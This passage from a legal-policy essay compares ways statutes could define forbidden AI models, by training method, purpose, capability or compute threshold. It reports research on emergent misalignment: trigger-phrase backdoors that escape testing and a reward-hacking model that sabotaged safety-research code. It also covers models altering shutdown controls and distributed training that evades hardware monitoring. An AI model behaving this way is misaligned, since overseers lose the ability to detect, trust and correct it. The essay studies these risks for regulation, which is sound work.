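provided that the conversations are independent. Suppose a company's tests put p at one in 100,000, and the chatbot has a million such conversations. The chance is then about 99.995%. The company knows that this will happen, although it doesn't want it to and may have spent years reducing the rate. On the broader reading, it would commit a felony by training almost any popular model.

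A drafter can avoid this by writing "for the purpose of" instead of "knowingly", but purpose is harder to prove, especially against the developer of a base model. PPC Land points out that such a developer can plausibly claim not to know what customers will do with the model. Somebody who fine-tunes a model on a thousand messages praising suicide cannot plausibly claim ignorance. The Supreme Court said in *McFadden* that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness, but this helps only if the statute makes clear what the defendant has to know.

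### Harmful behaviour from training for something else

Experiments since 2025 have shown that case G is a practical concern. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. On a larger set of questions, the rate was about 6%. When a user wrote that he was bored, some answers suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills.

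The team also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That model gave almost no harmful answers. The model trained on the original requests probably learned something general about the sort of assistant that would secretly sabotage its user, whereas the changed requests no longer implied sabotage. A law that classified training data by the assistant's answers alone would treat the two datasets as the same. In another version, the team put a trigger phrase in the examples with flawed code, and the model gave harmful answers almost only when a question contained the phrase. A developer who didn't know the phrase could test such a model without discovering the harmful behavior.

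Other researchers have reproduced the effect under different conditions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Some of these models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights, and in a larger one trained with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible kind. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also found the effect after reinforcement learning, and showed that fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired it.

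The flawed code and bad advice were deliberate, so these studies don't show how often the problem arises by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents that described how to cheat, then let it learn to cheat on programming tasks from the company's real training. The model became more harmful in other ways, and when they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. A company could presumably get a similar result unintentionally if its tasks were easy to cheat on and nobody noticed the cheating.

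The developer in case G does not intend the behaviour and usually does not know it will occur, because rates vary too much between models and datasets for anyone to be reasonably certain of the result beforehand. Whether he should have foreseen it depends on when he trained the model. Few developers could have predicted in 2024 that training a model on flawed code would lead it to give advice about sleeping pills, but a developer who trains on such code today has fair warning. A negligence rule would therefore become stricter as researchers publish more, even if its wording stayed the same. That may suit civil liability, but it is a harsh basis for a long prison sentence.

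Case G probably calls for a duty to test the model before release and repair it, since repair seems to take few resources. The retraining orders in Senate Bill 1493 would have been a suitable remedy, but a court could issue them only against someone who had knowingly broken the law. The bill also covered only training, so a developer who discovered the behaviour afterwards and left the chatbot online would have committed no new offence.

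A developer who wants a chatbot that encourages self-harm could also use this effect deliberately, by fine-tuning a model on flawed code without any texts about self-harm, although the resulting chatbot would be unreliable. A rule that prohibits certain training examples would not cover this, but a rule based on the developer's purpose would if prosecutors could prove that purpose.

### The free-speech objection

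In the United States, a ban on training a model to express something must satisfy the First Amendment. Opponents argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, so a state that forbids training towards certain answers is restricting a message. Industry groups made this argument in a letter about a narrower Wisconsin bill on chatbots and minors. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Wisconsin Bill Would Put Guardrails On Teen Use Of Humanlike AI Chatbots* (2026) also quotes a warning from Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that the bill could cover a maths tutor that remembers a pupil's difficulties and offers encouragement.

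The main reply is that lawmakers may regulate what software does even if code is also speech. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld the ban on tools for breaking digital locks. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech at all. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

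The reply is weaker for Tennessee's bill than for lock-breaking software. A program that unlocks a DVD does the same thing whatever the film is about, but encouraging suicide is harmful because of what the words mean. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. It struck down the parts of a state law against "advising" and "encouraging" suicide, and kept the part against assisting it. The ruling doesn't bind Tennessee, but the bill also used the word "encourage". Switching to "assist" might not be enough, because during training there is no particular person for the model to assist.

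A ban on emotional support would be harder still to defend, since comforting people is lawful and usually good. For the image tools, an American copy of the British offence would face an obstacle in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court protected some virtual images made without real children, though not obscene ones. British lawmakers work under the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows proportionate limits on expression. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026) prepared a memorandum on human rights when the government proposed the offence on intimate-image tools.

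### Results for the eight cases

The table compares Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493 with a hypothetical ban, modelled on section 72, on making, adapting or supplying a thing for use in encouraging self-harm. The bill's list of purposes includes suicide but not self-harm, so the comparison uses a version of the bill with "self-harm" in place of "suicide".

| Case | Senate Bill 1493 as introduced | "Made or adapted for use" |
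|---|---|---|
| A: full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| B: adapter, then shared | Yes for the training, no for the sharing | Yes for both |
| C: merging | Probably not | Yes, if that was the aim |
| D: prompts or steering | Doubtful | Yes, if somebody packages them for that use |
| E: gradient-free search | Yes | Yes |
| F: training on A's outputs | Yes, if the developer wants or expects the behaviour | Yes, if that was the aim |
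| G: side effect | No, unless the developer knew it would happen | No |
| H: research on a detector | Yes, unless a court applies the exclusion for internal research | Probably not |

The British wording does better on C and D because it doesn't depend on the word "train". A set of standing instructions is information in electronic form, so the wording would cover a person who writes and sells one for use in encouraging self-harm. It would not cover a journalist who types the same instructions to check a product's safety, because the journalist isn't making them for that use.

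The researcher in H wants his model to encourage self-harm, since otherwise he would have nothing to detect. Under the Tennessee wording, his good reason would not be a defence. The British wording depends on what the model is for, and his is for testing a detector. The same argument fails for abuse images, because a model made to produce them for a detector is still made to produce them. Section 72 therefore needs specific defences, which cover the security services and the regulator Ofcom in their official work, and anyone who proves that he acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It has no defence for research as such, but a university researcher who builds a detector could try to argue that he is helping to detect crime.

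## Definitions by what the finished model can do

A law can define a prohibited class by what the finished model can do, regardless of how or why the developer made it. Such a definition covers the developer in case G, who meant no harm, and it doesn't need rewriting when somebody invents a new training method. It suits dangers that come from a model's abilities. For example, a model that can break into a power station's computers is dangerous no matter who trained it or why.

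In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London proposed definitions of this kind for artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at most intellectual work.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently forbid superintelligence and also forbid systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would separately impose a pause on models above a compute threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence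 among the forbidden acts, and reports prison sentences of up to 20 years for some people who recklessly violate the law.

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill's sponsors define superintelligence as an AI that either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity.

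The comparison with humans doesn't specify which humans count. An ordinary adult can't translate Hungarian, diagnose a rash or write a sorting program, so a good chatbot already outperforms that person in many domains. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, a model must be far more capable to qualify. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the threshold at AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This narrows the class but still doesn't specify which humans.

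Nobody could safely test for the other half of the definition, because fully demonstrating the capability would mean causing the catastrophe. Officials would have to infer it from lesser capabilities, which is a good reason for a bill like this to list precursors. A ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would also come too late if the sponsors are right about the danger.

### Precursors and the words "could lead to"

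The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen's November 2026 article criticising the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six such characteristics and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including deployment inside a company.

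The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more: the capacity to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

These are capacities, and many more models have them than habitually use them. Any model that plays poker competently can deceive humans. An AI agent that edits its own saved instructions arguably modifies its own functions. "Uplift" means nothing without a baseline, since even a chemistry textbook helps a weapon designer who would otherwise have nothing. A court could sensibly narrow each of these terms, but the wording reported by Schlangen and Roll Call gives it little guidance.

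"Could lead to" sets no probability or time limit, and its effect depends on how it relates to the list. If the six traits are only examples, the class also includes anything else that could lead to superintelligence, and the ability to write software is an obvious candidate. If the six traits are the whole class, the phrase adds almost nothing. A judge might instead require both, so that a trait counts only if it is on the list and could lead to superintelligence in the system at hand. The poker program would then fall outside the class. Most courts have read the Federal Analogue Act in a similar way, but only after years of litigation in which defendants faced prison.

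### A model that someone could "easily" modify

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, went further in their earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at least equal to a person's in a wide variety of tasks. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the legislation as "forthcoming" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

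By 23 September the sponsors were describing the definition differently. Their press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, has "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed", and "most domains" where it had "a broad range". It also omits the words about easy modification, as does the definition in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But both are paraphrases, which tend to drop qualifying phrases, so the omission doesn't establish that S. 5493 itself dropped those words.

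A capability ban is easy to avoid unless it also covers models that could readily be given the forbidden capability. A developer could stop one easy step short of that capability and leave the step to customers. Or the developer could train the model to refuse hacking requests, knowing that a little fine-tuning would remove the refusals. American gun law faces the same problem with machine guns altered to prevent automatic fire, so it treats a gun as a machine gun if it "can be readily restored" to fire automatically. Courts can read "readily" broadly. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court applied the phrase to a gun that would have taken an eight-hour day to restore in a properly equipped machine shop.

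A drafter can state the AI version exactly. Let M be the model and P the set of changes that the law counts. Let k(m) be the cost of a change m, and S the score on a stated test. The definition covers M if

$$\max_{m \in P,\; k(m) \le c} S(m(M)) \ge t$$

A model is in the class if some permitted change costing no more than c brings its score to t or above. Making no change counts as a permitted change with zero cost, so a model that already scores t or above is also in the class.

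Suppose the test consists of 100 simulated break-ins, and these are the only changes available. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Cost | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40 |
| Better instructions and some software tools | $200 | 52 |
| An adapter trained on worked examples | $5,000 | 66 |
| A long reinforcement learning run | $400,000 | 83 |

With a cost limit c of $10,000 and a score threshold t of 60, the definition covers the model, because the adapter is affordable and reaches 66. If t rises to 70, the definition no longer covers the model. If c also rises to $1 million, it does again, because the reinforcement learning run is then affordable and reaches the threshold. At the original values of c and t, the model is excluded if only changes that leave the weights alone count, since the best score is then 52. It would also be excluded under a harder test on which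 the adapter reached only 55. The model file is the same in every case, so the class has no boundary until someone fixes the permitted changes, c, t and the test. A statute that says only "easily" leaves a court to decide all four.

The class also grows with time. Set c at $10,000 and t at 80, which keeps this model out today, and suppose the cost of the reinforcement learning run halves every year. It has to fall fortyfold. If h is the time that costs take to halve, the model enters the class after

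$$T = h \log_2\!\left(\frac{k}{c}\right) = 1 \times \log_2(40) \approx 5.3 \text{ years}$$

Everyone who lawfully downloaded the model would then possess a forbidden system, even though nobody had changed its weights. A drafter could prevent this by judging each model at the costs of its release date, but a published model would then stay lawful even after it became cheap to turn into a tool for break-ins. Another option is to set the cost limit c as a share of what it costs to train a comparable model from scratch. If modification and training costs fall at the same rate, the boundary doesn't move. The limit has to be well below the cost of training from scratch anyway, because a developer with enough money can turn a blank network into anything, so a high limit would cover every model.

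The law would also have to specify whose effort it measures, because a company can fine-tune its own unpublished model in an afternoon, while an outsider would first have to steal the weights.

Under this formula, a violation is easier to prove than compliance. A prosecutor needs to find only one change that works, but a developer who wants to know beforehand that his model is legal has to rule out every permitted change under the limit, including those nobody has thought of yet, and no amount of testing can do that. The legal threshold would also give developers a reason to want low scores on AI tests, the reverse of the usual incentive. A model trained to show an ability only after a trigger phrase, like one of the models in *Emergent Misalignment*, could pass a test that didn't include the phrase.

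### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that in turn builds still better AI, is the hardest capability to define and the one Casar most wants to stop. He told reporters that the bill targets it, according to Common Dreams. But the term appears only once in S. 5493, Schlangen found, and the bill never defines it. It instead relies on the trait about automating or greatly accelerating AI research to cover recursive self-improvement.

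That wording covers more than recursion because it doesn't require a loop. A model that speeds up a single round of research on some other AI would qualify. The wording would have to be fairly broad to be useful, because self-improvement doesn't have to involve a model rewriting its own weights. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists several ways AI could advance AI: better network designs, training methods, data and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory). A ban on self-modification alone would miss most of these.

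Descriptions of the process also differ on how much human involvement they allow. Common Dreams describes models that build more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A company could avoid that definition by having one employee approve each experiment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that help build new models "with little human involvement". That condition is harder to evade, but applying it requires a way to measure involvement. If the law had no such condition, it would cover a programmer who uses a chatbot to correct a training script.

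"Automate" and "greatly accelerate" sound like two degrees of the same thing, but they can come apart. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the research and does that share s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed and the tasks follow one another. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI does half the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast, because the human half still takes as long as before. If AI does 90% of the work at ten times the speed, research goes about 5.3 times as fast. The company in the first example has automated half its research but may not have "greatly" accelerated it. A tool that automatically searches for the best learning rate also automates part of AI research, but has little effect on the overall speed. The statute would need to state the share of research automated, the factor by which research speeds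 up, or both.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

At least one organization has tried to measure the acceleration. In early November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to Reason, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks with their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that the pace had roughly doubled and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

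Schlangen asks whether a doubling would count as "greatly" accelerating research. METR attributes most of the doubling to AI, but not all of it, so the doubling doesn't measure AI's effect alone. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplied more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been below 1.5. On this simple additive reading, AI made progress at least a third faster and at most twice as fast. I doubt two juries would agree on whether a third faster counts as "greatly".

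The estimate also measures something narrower than the bill's wording. Models could improve quickly on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers, while research as a whole sped up less, because deciding which experiments are worth running has neither. The split between AI and other causes depends on how fast Anthropic would have advanced without its own models, which nobody can observe. The result is also for only one company. It is useful evidence that AI already speeds up AI development, but a criminal court would have trouble using it to make a finding about any particular model, because the measured acceleration is that of a whole company, including its staff and chips.

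### Khanna's ban and Casar's "skinny bill"

Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a definition based on what a model does. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes his planned Human Control Over AI Act, relying on CNBC's account of a summary. The Act would forbid recursive self-improvement and models that alter their main goals, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Both prohibitions would last until the government had safeguards ready and a new agency had approved the activity. Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system.

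The part about shutdown controls is the best drafted in any of these proposals because it names a specific thing the model must not alter, and an inspector could check a log for the alteration. It would not cover a model that could alter its controls but hasn't, so the law would apply later than S. 5493 would. However, a developer would know what to watch for. The part about recursive self-improvement has the same problem as before, and "on their own" might again let a company avoid the law by having someone click "approve".

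Casar's latest proposal is narrower than his own bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. According to Reason, he pointed to S. 5493 when asked how the ban would work. A skinny bill based on that text would need the definition that the long bill lacks. If a court read the precursor trait narrowly, the long bill would still restrain the largest developers through the pause and the new department's powers, but a skinny bill would have no other provisions to restrain them.

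Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. A loose definition would do much less damage in that bill, because a company that wrongly thought it was covered would file an unnecessary report, whereas under S. 5493 it might abandon a lawful project for fear of prison. The audits could also supply the measurements that a later ban would need.

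S. 5493 and its House counterpart were still in committee in late 2026 and will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers but lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and President Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence.

### Whether existing models already qualify

Schlangen mainly objects that S. 5493 would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now. He relies on the sponsors' own press release, which states that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities match traits on the list. He adds that "automate" has no qualifying adverb, so the argument about "greatly" may never arise.

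Casar had in effect answered this objection before Schlangen wrote. In the September press release, he said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity for AI to develop new AI in place of humans. Sanders told the Associated Press that it doesn't take a genius to say "slow it down". If the bill is meant to stop this work at the leading companies, it covers their current models by design, and anyone who calls it over-inclusive for that reason disagrees with its aim.

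The answer is weaker for everyone else. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. But the precursor ban, as Schlangen describes it, also covers possession and funding. If a widely used model displays one trait, a hospital that runs a copy of it possesses a forbidden system. The Standard reports that the pause bars companies from deploying unreleased systems, which suggests that the sponsors expected released ones to stay in use. A judge might therefore read the traits narrowly, because otherwise the precursor ban would remove much of what the pause leaves on the market. The sponsors could fix this by stating which existing products they mean to ban.

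Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Explosives laws routinely do this, and Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act covers substances based on what they are "capable of" doing. The fair-notice problem is more serious. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so a company that tests its models carefully learns things that could be used to convict it, while one that does no testing can plead ignorance. Requiring companies to test their models would remove that advantage.

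### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament shortly before S. 5493 reached the Senate. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the campaign group drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

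Its core definition covers AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work. The definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. It would exclude a model that outperformed every living mathematician but had no means of defeating the authorities, and might include one that was useless at mathematics but could shut down the police's communications and the power grid. Since both bills are motivated by fear of losing human control, this definition arguably captures their concern better than a comparison between machines and people in "most domains".

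The words "because of" narrow the definition considerably. A program that steals passwords from online shops circumvents the law in one sense, but it doesn't seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities. Under the reported text of S. 5493, its hacking ability alone might be enough. But the "because of" wording would require a court to predict a struggle between an AI system and the state, with no precedent and no safe way to test the prediction.

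The British bill is also more lenient on precursors. It would prohibit superintelligent AI but "monitor and restrict" its precursors, while the American bill would prohibit both. Monitoring lets officials discover that a trait is harmless, or more common than they thought, before anyone goes to prison over it. ControlAI also uses the term "precursor" more broadly. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* accepts that a ban on new data centres could be seen as blunt regulation of a precursor, so the term can cover the inputs for building superintelligence as well as a model's traits.

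### The eight cases with a capability as the target

This test replaces encouragement of self-harm with a different forbidden result, the capacity to break into computer systems without human help. The middle column shows how a ban on any system that displays this capacity would apply. The last column lists the additional models that an "easily modified" clause would cover, assuming the law has defined the clause's terms.

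| Case | Does the ban cover the result? | What "easily modified" adds |
|---|---|---|
| A: full fine-tuning | Yes | The original model, if the training was cheap |
| B: adapter, then shared | Yes, once somebody combines it with the base model | Every copy of the base model |
| C: merging | Yes | Both source models |
| D: prompts or steering | Yes, if "system" includes them | The bare model, if prompts count as a change |
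| E: gradient-free search | Yes | The original model, if the search was cheap |
| F: training on A's outputs | Yes, if the new model gains the capacity | Any model that cheap distillation could bring to that level |
| G: side effect | Yes | The original model, if the training was cheap |
| H: research on a detector | Yes, without an exemption | The original model, if the training was cheap |

This form of definition covers C, D, E and G more easily than any other. G is also far more likely with a capability than with a cruel chatbot, because training a model to find faults in ordinary programs teaches it much of what an attacker needs. The definition also applies regardless of motive in case H, although security researchers routinely build attack tools to help them repair the weaknesses they find.

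Case B has the strangest result. The developer may have spent $5,000 on his adapter, but once he posts it online, anyone can use it to modify the base model for almost nothing. Every copy of the base model then enters the class at once, including copies held by people who have never heard of the adapter. A drafter could count the full cost of making the adapter, wherever the user got it, but then somebody who has both the adapter and the base model might possess nothing illegal. It would be simpler to ban supplying the adapter, as the British image-tool offences would, without restricting the base model.

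## Definitions by the amount of training or change

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will take before starting it, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A law can therefore define a prohibited class by a number, usually a compute threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP). Every run above the threshold belongs to the class, whether the developer used LoRA, PiSSA or random noise. This can replace a description of the method only if more computation reliably means more of whatever the law is trying to prevent.

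### The European one-third test

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act recognises that someone else may modify such a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when that person becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that trained the original model.

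This rule imposes duties, not a ban. A company that exceeds the one-third threshold may continue, and its documentation need only cover the modification. If the original model has "systemic risk", the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

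Some developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can neither find out the figure nor estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

The one-third figure is only an "indicative" test of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The figure does not appear to have changed since 2025, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave it in April 2026. The FAQ also described modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission issued them on 18 July 2025.

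The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

### Working out the number

For most large language models, a simple formula gives the training compute:

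$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. The formula multiplies by 6 because each token takes about two operations per weight to pass forward through the network and about four more to calculate the gradient.

Take a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

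One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of several hundred novels, would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. Using an adapter wouldn't change the comparison much, because the text still has to pass through the whole model.

The number of weights cancels out when one run's compute is divided by the other's, so the company would reach one third only by training on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used. The Commission chose a ratio because, under a fixed limit, a person modifying a large model could use less data before reaching it than a person modifying a small one.

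The fallback figures lack this advantage. If the example model, which is below 10²⁵ FLOP, is not classed as having systemic risk, a modifier who knows its training compute may use up to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP before becoming a provider. A modifier who can't estimate that compute may use only 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 63 times less. The test is therefore stricter for modifiers when the original developer keeps the training compute secret. In practice, though, a modifier who knows the number of weights can often make a reasonable guess at the number of tokens, and so estimate the compute.

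The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer who reports 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may really have used 2.2 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold. This margin of error matters little for a duty to keep documents, but if exceeding the threshold were a crime, a defendant near it could argue that the prosecution had not proved he was above it.

### Merging, distillation and the count

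Merging and distillation can transfer a great deal of ability with very little new computation, so the result of applying a compute-based definition depends on which models' compute is counted. The Commission counts cumulative compute both for deciding whether a model has systemic risk and for models that have it. This includes the compute used to train any models whose weights the developer has combined.

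Suppose somebody averages two fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-weight model. Counting the full training of both gives about 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. But both versions began with the same pre-training run, and counting that run only once gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Counting it once makes more sense, because averaging two near-copies doesn't double what a model has learned, but the guidelines don't specify which count to use.

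For distillation, the count excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It includes the compute used to generate examples for the student with the teacher, even discarded ones, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission made this exception because model-generated public data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could exploit the exception by publishing the examples before training on them.

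### When a small change matters a great deal

The Commission reasonably expects a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, but a far smaller modification can do so too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, training on 6,000 examples of flawed code made GPT-4o harmful. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on the 70-billion-weight model would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the one-third threshold.

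Most of the compute used to train a large model goes into teaching it language and facts. A developer who wants a chatbot to encourage self-harm doesn't have to repeat that training, because an existing model can already hold a persuasive conversation.

This gap may be tolerable for the EU's purposes, since if everyone who fine-tunes a model had to produce documents, they would mostly go unread. A ban on self-harm chatbots with the same threshold would miss almost everyone it was meant for. The training in cases A, B, E and G would normally fall far below the threshold, and D involves no training. C and F would depend on how the law counts inherited compute. The ban would not cover the researcher in H, but only because his run is as small as the one in A. Lowering the threshold to 10¹⁹ FLOP would cover the 100-million-token run, but it would also cover a company that fine-tunes the same model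 on 100 million tokens of insurance claims, and no compute threshold can separate the two.

A law could instead limit how much of the model changes, but the share of altered weights is a poor measure. One step of full fine-tuning on a harmless sentence can alter nearly every weight by a tiny amount. A limit on the share of altered weights would therefore cover that step and might miss a rank-1 adapter that transforms the model's behaviour.

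A numerical limit is more useful when it applies to the harmful material. The ban on "prohibited examples" discussed earlier had no scale limit, so it covered ordinary pre-training. If 0.001% of the 15 trillion pre-training tokens encourage self-harm, that is 150 million tokens, more than the entire smaller fine-tuning run, so a limit on the total number of harmful tokens would still cover the wrong developer. A limit on their share of the training data would work better, because prohibited examples might make up most of the data in case A. The developer could dilute them with harmless text, but this would take a lot of text and might weaken the intended behaviour.

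### Caps in a draft treaty

Compute limits are better suited to dangers that come from scale. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, uses them as prohibitions in its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would require monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP, and would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP and any training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

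*Article II* of a closely related treaty text, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This includes gradient-free search but probably not plain averaging of two models, because averaging doesn't optimise anything. Post-training means any run after a model's pre-training, and any training of a model made before the treaty took effect. A developer therefore couldn't get the higher limit by calling further work on an old model continued pre-training.

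The table converts each limit into tokens for the 70-billion-weight model.

| Limit | FLOP | Tokens it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: monitoring begins | 10²² | 24 billion |
| EU fallback, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| Draft treaty: ban on post-training | 10²³ | 240 billion |
| Draft treaty: ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 2.4 trillion |
| EU one-third test | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
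| EU fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |

The treaty would prohibit the original training of this model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would not even require monitoring for fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens. Because the treaty's limits are fixed amounts of compute, larger models reach them with fewer tokens. For a model with a trillion weights, the ban on post-training would begin at about 17 billion tokens.

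MIRI's team admits that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and it chose a cautious limit because setting one too high could be disastrous. Its limit on all training is below the compute used to train several models that were already public in 2025. The team estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

The two texts also count operations differently. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the arithmetic. *Article II* uses either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Training with 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't lower the count under either text, but a developer who uses 32-bit arithmetic could reach the treaty's limit sooner.

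### The definition of a chip cluster

Inspectors can't determine a FLOP count from outside a building, so the draft treaty also regulates hardware. Countries would have to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster", which originally meant any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are "networked to perform workloads together".

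The cluster limit reinforces the training cap, because 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But a hundred sites of that size working together without any loss of speed would reach the cap in about two weeks. A single site could finish the 100-million-token fine-tuning run in an hour and a half.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines training spread across several sites. Each site would calculate gradients on its own share of the data and exchange the results over ordinary internet connections. The original definition already covered such a network because the chips would be working together, but an inspector would struggle to prove that they were. An inspector who found one site would see a small set of chips below the limit, and the owner could deny that it was connected to the others.

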